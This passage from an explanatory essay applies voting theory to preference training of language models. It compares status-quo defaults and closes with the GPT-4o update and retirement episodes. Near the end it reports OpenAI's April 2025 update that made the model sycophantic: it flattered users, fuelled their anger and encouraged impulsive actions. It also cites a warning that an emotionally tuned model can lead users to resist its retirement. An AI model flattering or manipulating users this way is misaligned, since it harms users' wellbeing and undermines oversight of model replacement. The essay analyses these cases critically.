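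Pásztor and colleagues suggest using the Follower when a user rejects the first response and asks for another. The table shows how many of the nine raters would have seen their favourite among A, B and C after each attempt. The last row uses a fixed list ordered by margin over r.

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the lottery | 36% | 55% | 66% |
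| Leader, then Follower (A, C, B) | 44% | 67% | 100% |
| List by margin over r (B, A, C) | 33% | 78% | 100% |

Most of the advantage over the lottery comes from not repeating a response, and any ranked list also avoids repeats. A Follower is still useful for a model that has to write its second attempt from scratch.

In tests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the Leader did about as well as a Nash-trained model. Each beat the original model in 72 to 73 percent of comparisons, and they were even against each other. The Follower's response beat the Leader's 60.5 percent of the time. Asking the Nash-trained model to improve its own answer gave no such gain (49.3 percent), so training for a second attempt seems to matter. The judge was the preference model used in training, which may inflate the scores of all the trained models. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower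 did better than the Leader on AlpacaEval 2 but worse at following checkable instructions, with 62 percent accuracy against the Leader's 72 percent.

### Average satisfaction

Majorities show which response more people prefer, but not how much they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much user satisfaction a rule can lose as a result. They assume that each response gives each user a level of satisfaction between 0 and 1, which the developer cannot observe. Each user labels pairs with some randomness, following a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own satisfaction levels, and a number β sets how reliably the labels reflect differences in satisfaction. At β = 5, a user whose satisfaction is 1 with one response and 0 with another chooses the first 99.3 percent of the time.

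A rule's distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average that the rule achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited labels. The main result follows from a simple fact. If at least half the labels favour x over y, the average satisfaction with x is at least 1/k of that with y, where

k = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, k is about 2.5. The loss can occur because a majority that slightly prefers x may outvote a minority that strongly prefers y.

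A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with any response, including the one with the highest average satisfaction. It therefore achieves at least 1/k of that average, or 39 percent at β = 5. If each user supplies only one label, no rule can guarantee more when there are many options. The proven guarantee for the Borda count is 1/k², or 16 percent at the same β.

The same reasoning gives the margin-over-status-quo rule a guarantee of 1/k². If the most satisfying response loses to r and the winner beats r, the winner's average satisfaction is at least 1/k of r's, and r's is at least 1/k of the best response's. When the rule falls back on margins, the Borda proof gives the same figure with r as the only rival. The conservative rule has no such guarantee, because in a cycle it can keep a default that satisfies nobody.

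These are worst cases, so a rule with a weaker guarantee may still do better on ordinary prompts. They also assume a large population and no limit on how far the model can move from its reference policy. When there is a limit, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy that is no further from the reference. Nash learning keeps its 1/k guarantee in this comparison, and Halpern and colleagues note that it does so for any reference policy and any penalty weight. But if the reference policy almost never gives a good response, the best average within reach may be very low, and 39 percent of it lower still.

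Standard RLHF can do far worse under such a limit. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, a, b and c. Most people are fully satisfied with c, slightly satisfied with a and not at all with b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the labels compare a or b with c. The minority reliably chooses b over c, which can give b a slightly higher reward than a. Response c has the highest reward, but the reference policy gives it so rarely that the model can in effect give only a or b. Training then favors b, and the resulting distortion grows exponentially with β.

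Here c is a fixed opponent, so training on win rate against c would make the same mistake. A status-quo rule with c as the default would keep c, but a model tied to that reference policy could rarely produce c. A developer should therefore be wary of comparing candidates only with a default that the trained model will rarely produce. Comparing a directly with b would have shown that most people prefer a.

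### A draw or a default

The table compares the results for the nine raters. The last column shows how many would prefer that everyone get the most popular alternative instead.

| Rule | Result | Prefer the result to r | Prefer the most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | r | – | 78% (B) |
| Margin over status quo | B | 78% | 67% (A) |
| Borda count with r | B | 78% | 67% (A) |
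| Minimax | A | 67% | 56% (C) |
| Maximal lottery | A, B or C at random | 64% on average | 50% (A, B or C) |

The lottery is arguably the rule that is fairest to the options, because it treats them all alike and nobody can change the result by choosing a different default. Its drawback is clearest in the original prompt, from someone wondering whether to leave a steady job and write a novel. If two people in the same position ask, there is a 37 percent chance that the model encourages one and advises the other against it. Language models already vary their answers, but a developer may not want them to vary here. The developer could instead draw once for each prompt and train the model to give that response every time. The answers would then be consistent, but the choice would still be random.

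The lottery may also produce a response that most people like less than another. A third of the time the model gives C, although seven of the nine raters prefer B. Any choice from a cycle overrules some majority, so the lottery only changes how often each majority is overruled.

Randomising doesn't ensure that minorities get their share either. Kim and colleagues point out that if 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty give that response every time. In the nine-rater example, a third of the panel likes B best, but the lottery picks B only a ninth of the time. Drawing a rater at random and giving that person's favourite would match the shares exactly, at 4/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C. But the developer would need to know each rater's first choice, because panels with different favourites can have the same totals for each pair.

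With a default r, the chosen response always beats or draws with r. A lottery that includes r as an option guarantees this only on average. If r beats A, A beats B, and B beats r, the lottery sometimes gives A, although most raters prefer r to A. The margin-over-status-quo rule always gives B. However, this rule treats the default differently from the other options, so whoever chooses the default can influence the winner.

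A developer can combine the two by screening the candidates against r and then drawing from a maximal lottery among the survivors. Every response the model gives would beat r by majority vote, and the rule would treat the surviving candidates alike. A poor default would do less harm than under the margin rule, because it could let weak candidates through but could not decide among the survivors. The answers would still vary from user to user, and raters would have to compare every pair of survivors whenever there was no Condorcet winner. In the nine-rater example, all three candidates survive and the probabilities stay at 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9.

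## Whether a base model's output can serve as the status quo

The obvious status quo is the output the model would give if training changed nothing. Every developer already has a model that produces this output, because training starts from a base model. "Base model" can mean either a raw pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, or a supervised fine-tuned one.

The output of a base model, or of any other model that preference training starts from, has a weaker claim to be the status quo than it seems. If training fails, the developer doesn't normally release the starting model. People keep using the model already in service, so that model's response has the best claim to be the status quo, although it has problems of its own.

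### What the role requires

The theorem of Gibbard, Hylland and Weymark only needs one option to be on every menu, and a line of gibberish would do. But status-quo rules also rest on the idea that a majority should not end up with something it likes less than what it has. That idea makes sense only if people really do have the default. Taken together, the two arguments give five conditions:

- People get the default if the vote chooses nothing else.
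- It is available for every prompt, throughout a round of voting.
- All raters in a round see the same version.
- Raters understand it well enough to compare it with the candidates.
- Nobody with a stake in the result picks it.

Shapiro and Talmon quote the university president Clark Kerr, who called the status quo "the only solution that cannot be vetoed". This is true only if the default is in force. A developer can veto a discarded training checkpoint by never releasing it.

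All raters have to see the same version of the default, because otherwise the vote has no clear meaning. Suppose all nine raters would prefer a candidate to a poor version of the default but would prefer a good version to the candidate. If five see the poor version and four see the good one, the candidate passes 5–4, but the result reflects only which version each rater saw. The default can still change between rounds.

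The last condition is needed because, in a cycle, whoever chooses the default can often choose the winner.

### Should existing count for anything?

Shapiro and Talmon quote a comment by Kenneth Arrow that the status quo has "a built-in edge" over all alternative proposals. Arrow presented this as an empirical fact, mainly about legislation, so it doesn't settle whether the status quo should have that edge.

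In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the economist James Buchanan argued that any change has to start from the existing rules, and that people make plans based on what they expect those rules to be. He cared more about predictability than stability, so the rules could change as long as people could foresee the changes.

In one of Shapiro and Talmon's models, voters also consider the burden of a change and support it only if their gain outweighs that burden. When a language model changes, users might have to rewrite prompts, check that old work still runs, and get used to a new tone.

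Suppose a new model would make six of nine users better off by 2 points and the other three worse off by 1 point, but the switch itself would make every user worse off by 3 points. A comparison of responses alone would favour the new model 6–3, but all nine users would oppose the change once they included the loss from switching. If the developer switched anyway, and switching back would also make everyone worse off by 3 points, all nine would oppose that too. The loss from switching is therefore a reason to keep whichever model people are already using, but it is not evidence of which model is better.

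Buchanan denied that he was defending the status quo on its merits, and thought that almost everyone would prefer some other arrangement. He suggested that people are more likely to respect inherited rules if they would expect similar terms from renegotiating them. By that standard, a default that users would never have agreed to has little in its favour except that it already exists.

Privileging the status quo can also prevent a society from learning whether innovations are any good, as the economist Charles Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*. He explores giving different people different treatments and adjusting the share who get each one as evidence comes in. A developer can do something similar by trying a new model on a small share of users before deciding whether to replace the old one.

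### Four possible anchors

The table compares four anchors on the five conditions. A fixed refusal is a standard sentence, such as "I can't help with that."

| Condition | Raw pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | Deployed model | Fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force if nothing wins | No | Only if the developer would release it | Yes | Only if the alternative is no service |
| Available for every prompt | Yes | Yes | Until the developer retires it | Yes |
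| Same for all raters | If stored | If stored | If stored, without personalisation | Yes |
| Intelligible | Often not | Yes | Yes, and familiar to some | Yes |
| Free of interested choice | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The raw pretrained model's output is the worst choice for the status quo. Given the question about leaving a steady job to write a novel, the model might answer, but it might also continue the text as a forum post or add more questions. Hardly anyone relies on such output for advice, and it is such a weak default that it would leave most cycles unbroken.

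A base model's output is attractive as the status quo mainly because no earlier panel of raters has shaped it. But the developer still chose its training data, and the data favour some people over others. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrate this with an invented AI assistant that learns from past reviews of conference papers. Reviewers who write more have more influence on the reference policy, and they tend to be senior, work at top institutions and speak English as a first language. The slides suggest giving every reviewer equal weight. That would be hard in pretraining, because much of the text has no known author.

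A default that reflects one group's taste doesn't necessarily help that group. In the nine-rater example, suppose the training data favour the four raters who like A best, so that the default is a near-copy of A. C then wins, as it did when the default was an exact copy, and C is the candidate those four raters like least. If there were no cycle, or if the default beat every candidate, the same bias could help them.

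The fine-tuned model gives readable answers, but it is the status quo only if the developer would release it without further training. This is most plausible for a developer with no earlier product. Cha and Cho note that preference training methods almost always use the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, and that most research takes this choice for granted. This use doesn't make it the status quo, because a reference policy is just the model from which training penalises departures.

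A base model's output is also easy to manipulate as a status quo. A training run produces many checkpoints, and a developer could choose a weak one without disclosing it to make the finished model look better by comparison. Doing this with the deployed model is riskier, because users would have to use the weak version and could leave for a competitor. That doesn't make the deployed model neutral, because the same company trained it and its default behavior may already include habits that the company finds profitable.

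"The deployed model" can also mean several things. A company may serve different models to free and paying users, and a model may answer the same question differently depending on what it has stored about the user. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a default model that draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. Each user then has a slightly different status quo. A panel can only vote on an unpersonalised version, which may not be what any panel member would receive.

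A fixed refusal avoids these complications, since it never varies and everyone understands it. Whether it is actually the status quo depends on the situation. Shapiro and Talmon distinguish between moving a hospital, where the status quo is the present site, and choosing a site for a new one, where the status quo is no new hospital. Similarly, a refusal could be the true status quo for a service that doesn't exist yet, but for an established chatbot it is an artificial default. How hard it is to beat also depends on the prompt. Most raters may want a refusal when someone asks for help building a weapon, and any candidate should have to beat it, but almost any response to a request for a soup recipe would beat a refusal.

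### One draw, the likeliest response or all of them

Except for the refusal, these anchors are models, and a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. The developer has to decide what counts as its response. Suppose the deployed model's possible answers are the three defaults that made A, B and C win in an earlier example, and that it gives them 30, 40 and 30 percent of the time. The winner then depends on how the developer turns these answers into a default:

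| What serves as the default | Winner |
|---|---|
| One random draw | A 30%, B 40%, C 30% |
| The most likely response | B |
| All three responses, weighted by probability | A |

In the last row, the average margins over the default are +1.4 for A, +0.2 for B and −3.2 for C. A and B are viable, and A beats B 6–3.

The most likely response can be quite untypical, even though it looks like a natural compromise. Suppose a model gives sensible advice 98 percent of the time, in thousands of different wordings, and a stock disclaimer 2 percent of the time, always in the same words. The disclaimer could easily be the most likely response. The most likely response may also be hard to find, because choosing the most likely next word at every step doesn't always produce the most likely text.

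Strictly speaking, the status quo is the base model's whole output distribution, because users will keep sampling from it if nothing changes. The developer could approximate it by storing several samples and having every rater compare each candidate with all of them. With 16 candidates, nine raters and five samples, this takes 720 labels per prompt, compared with 144 for a single sample.

It would be cheaper to have a separate panel rank five of the base model's outputs for each prompt and store the middle one as the status quo. If each output has a 20 percent chance of being useless, the middle one of five is useless only about 6 percent of the time. The ranking takes at most ten comparisons per prompt, though the five outputs could themselves form a cycle. This method removes unusually good and unusually bad outputs, but it also hides how unreliable the deployed model is, and that unreliability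 may be what users want to change.

### Better on every prompt, worse overall

A default that differs by prompt also limits what the vote can guarantee. Suppose five raters compare an old and a new model's responses to three prompts, and the table shows which response they prefer.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two raters | New | New | New |
| Third rater | New | Old | Old |
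| Fourth rater | Old | New | Old |
| Fifth rater | Old | Old | New |

The new response wins 3–2 on every prompt, but three of the five raters prefer the old response on two prompts out of three. If raters judge a model by how often they prefer its answers, a majority would therefore keep the old model. Voting theorists call this Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

A developer who screens responses prompt by prompt should also hold a final vote between the finished model and the deployed one, because people adopt or lose a model as a whole. The voters should have used both models for some time, since a single response doesn't show what a model is like to use regularly.

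### How many votes a good default should require

Under simple majority rule, replacing an excellent default takes no more votes than replacing a terrible one. Manski (2024) argues in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* that the votes needed for change should depend on how satisfied people are with the status quo.

His argument measures satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 that allows comparisons between people. Suppose everyone's satisfaction with the default is u, and a share p of them vote for a candidate. Those who vote for it would have a satisfaction between u and 1 with the candidate, and the rest would have one between 0 and u. The candidate's average satisfaction therefore lies between

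pu and p + (1 − p)u

This range always includes u, so the vote alone cannot show which option is better on average. Manski's solution is to compare the worst possible mistakes. If the developer keeps the default, the most that people could lose on average is the top of the range minus u, which equals p(1 − u). If the developer adopts the candidate, the most they could lose is u minus the bottom of the range, or u(1 − p). Adopting the candidate risks less when

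p(1 − u) > u(1 − p), which simplifies to p > u

The default should be replaced only if the share of votes for change exceeds the average satisfaction with the default. Manski proves that the same rule holds when people differ in how satisfied they are. People have less to lose by replacing a worse default.

He analyses a single proposal and a whole population, but the threshold can also serve as a screen for the nine raters. The last column shows the winner if the margin-over-status-quo rule then chooses among the candidates that pass:

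| Average satisfaction with r | Votes needed | Candidates that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 of 9 | A, B, C | B |
| 0.6 | 6 of 9 | A, B | A |
| 0.7 | 7 of 9 | B | B |
| 0.8 | 8 of 9 | None | r |

With a poor default, a candidate needs only two votes to pass, so it could pass even though seven of nine raters like it less than r. This removes the protection for majorities that motivated screening. A developer could keep that protection by requiring a simple majority or Manski's threshold, whichever is higher.

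Manski knows of no existing voting procedure with a threshold that rises with satisfaction. Fixed supermajority thresholds, such as three-fifths or two-thirds, do not depend on satisfaction, and neither does a simple majority. He notes that a planner who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome would never replace the default.

The method needs a numerical measure of how satisfied people are with the status quo, which pairwise labels don't provide. Manski justifies treating the two options differently because people have experienced the status quo and can therefore report how satisfied they are with it. This reasoning applies to a deployed model, whose users can rate it after months of use, but not to a raw pretrained model, which hardly anyone has used in this way.

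### Rejecting every candidate

A candidate may beat the deployed model and still be bad, because the deployed model may be worse. Dodgson's protest candidate addresses this by letting voters reject everyone on the ballot. Chatbot Arena similarly lets people vote that both responses are bad instead of choosing one. A rater who does so places both responses below an absolute floor, the minimum that rater considers acceptable.

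However, these votes don't always show whether a majority of raters finds a candidate acceptable. Suppose nine raters compare A and B. Four choose A, three choose B, and two say that both are bad. The four who chose A presumably find it acceptable and the last two don't, but the three who chose B may or may not. The number who find A acceptable could therefore be anywhere from four to seven, and a majority is five. Asking raters about each candidate separately would settle the question.

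Raters may also apply different minimum standards. One may call a response bad because it contains a factual error, and another because it is dull. It helps to give them a concrete alternative, for example by asking whether they would rather get this response or a fixed refusal that plainly says the model can't help. A fixed refusal is an odd status quo for an established chatbot, but it works well for this comparison.

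A floor can't replace a default, because it doesn't determine what happens when every candidate fails. For new legislation, Shapiro and Talmon suggest that a vote for having no law should send the drafters back to write a better proposal. A developer can likewise sample new candidates, but the deployed model keeps answering in the meantime. It therefore works best to require a candidate to beat both the refusal and the deployed model's response.

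### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI ran something close to a vote between a deployed model and its possible replacement when it tested an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the update, and most automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, completing the rollout on April 25.

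The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and took about a day to restore the previous version.

OpenAI gave no vote shares, so it isn't certain that a majority preferred the update, but a status-quo rule using the same evidence would probably have approved it. Comparing the update with a real and familiar default did not prevent the mistake, because the comparison measured the wrong thing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may enjoy praise in one conversation and be worse off after months of it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training, so the test favored some of the same qualities that training had rewarded.

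A higher threshold might not have helped either, since nobody knows how large the majority was. Manski's threshold could even have made matters worse later. If the flattering version had stayed and users had rated it highly, their satisfaction would have raised the threshold for replacing it.

Most of OpenAI's remedies were outside the vote. It decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In voting terms, the second change gives some experts a veto over what the majority likes. The default was still valuable as a fallback, because the previous version still worked and OpenAI could go back to it within a day.

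### A model that users wanted back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, observed that GPT-4o had been the default for most of them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the protests that followed. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others felt they had lost a companion. Three days after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people depended on for their work.

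*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the protest's hashtag. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to it. Many users objected to losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues that compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the change. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20 to 33 percent.

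None of this shows that most users preferred GPT-4o. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), though at ChatGPT's scale that could be hundreds of thousands of people. That figure isn't a fair vote either, because people had to select GPT-4o themselves, and by then they were comparing it with newer models. Most likely, a small minority cared a great deal, which a majority vote would not have registered.

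It is also unclear how much weight their attachment should have. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, the quality that makes a model risky could also protect it from retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) adds that attachment may lead companies to keep old models in service longer, including models with known safety flaws.

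The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI had used feedback from GPT-4o's supporters to shape GPT-5.1, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had built workflows around that model asked for it back. The campaign for GPT-4o was still going in October, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model as an archive, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In November, Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported similar complaints from people who considered that model's replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

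Each replacement thus gained its own defenders, as one would expect if people's attachment depends partly on what they are used to. This attachment is not evidence that the old model gives better answers, but losing the model still leaves these users worse off. Developers can reduce that harm without giving anyone a veto. Axios reported that when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the previous one for three months. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar transition period for organisations.

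Keeping two models available also removes part of the voting problem. A panel has to settle a cycle only if everyone must receive the same response, and users who can choose between models don't all need to agree. Somebody still has to pick the default for users who don't choose a model, and the developer still has to decide which responses to train each model to give.
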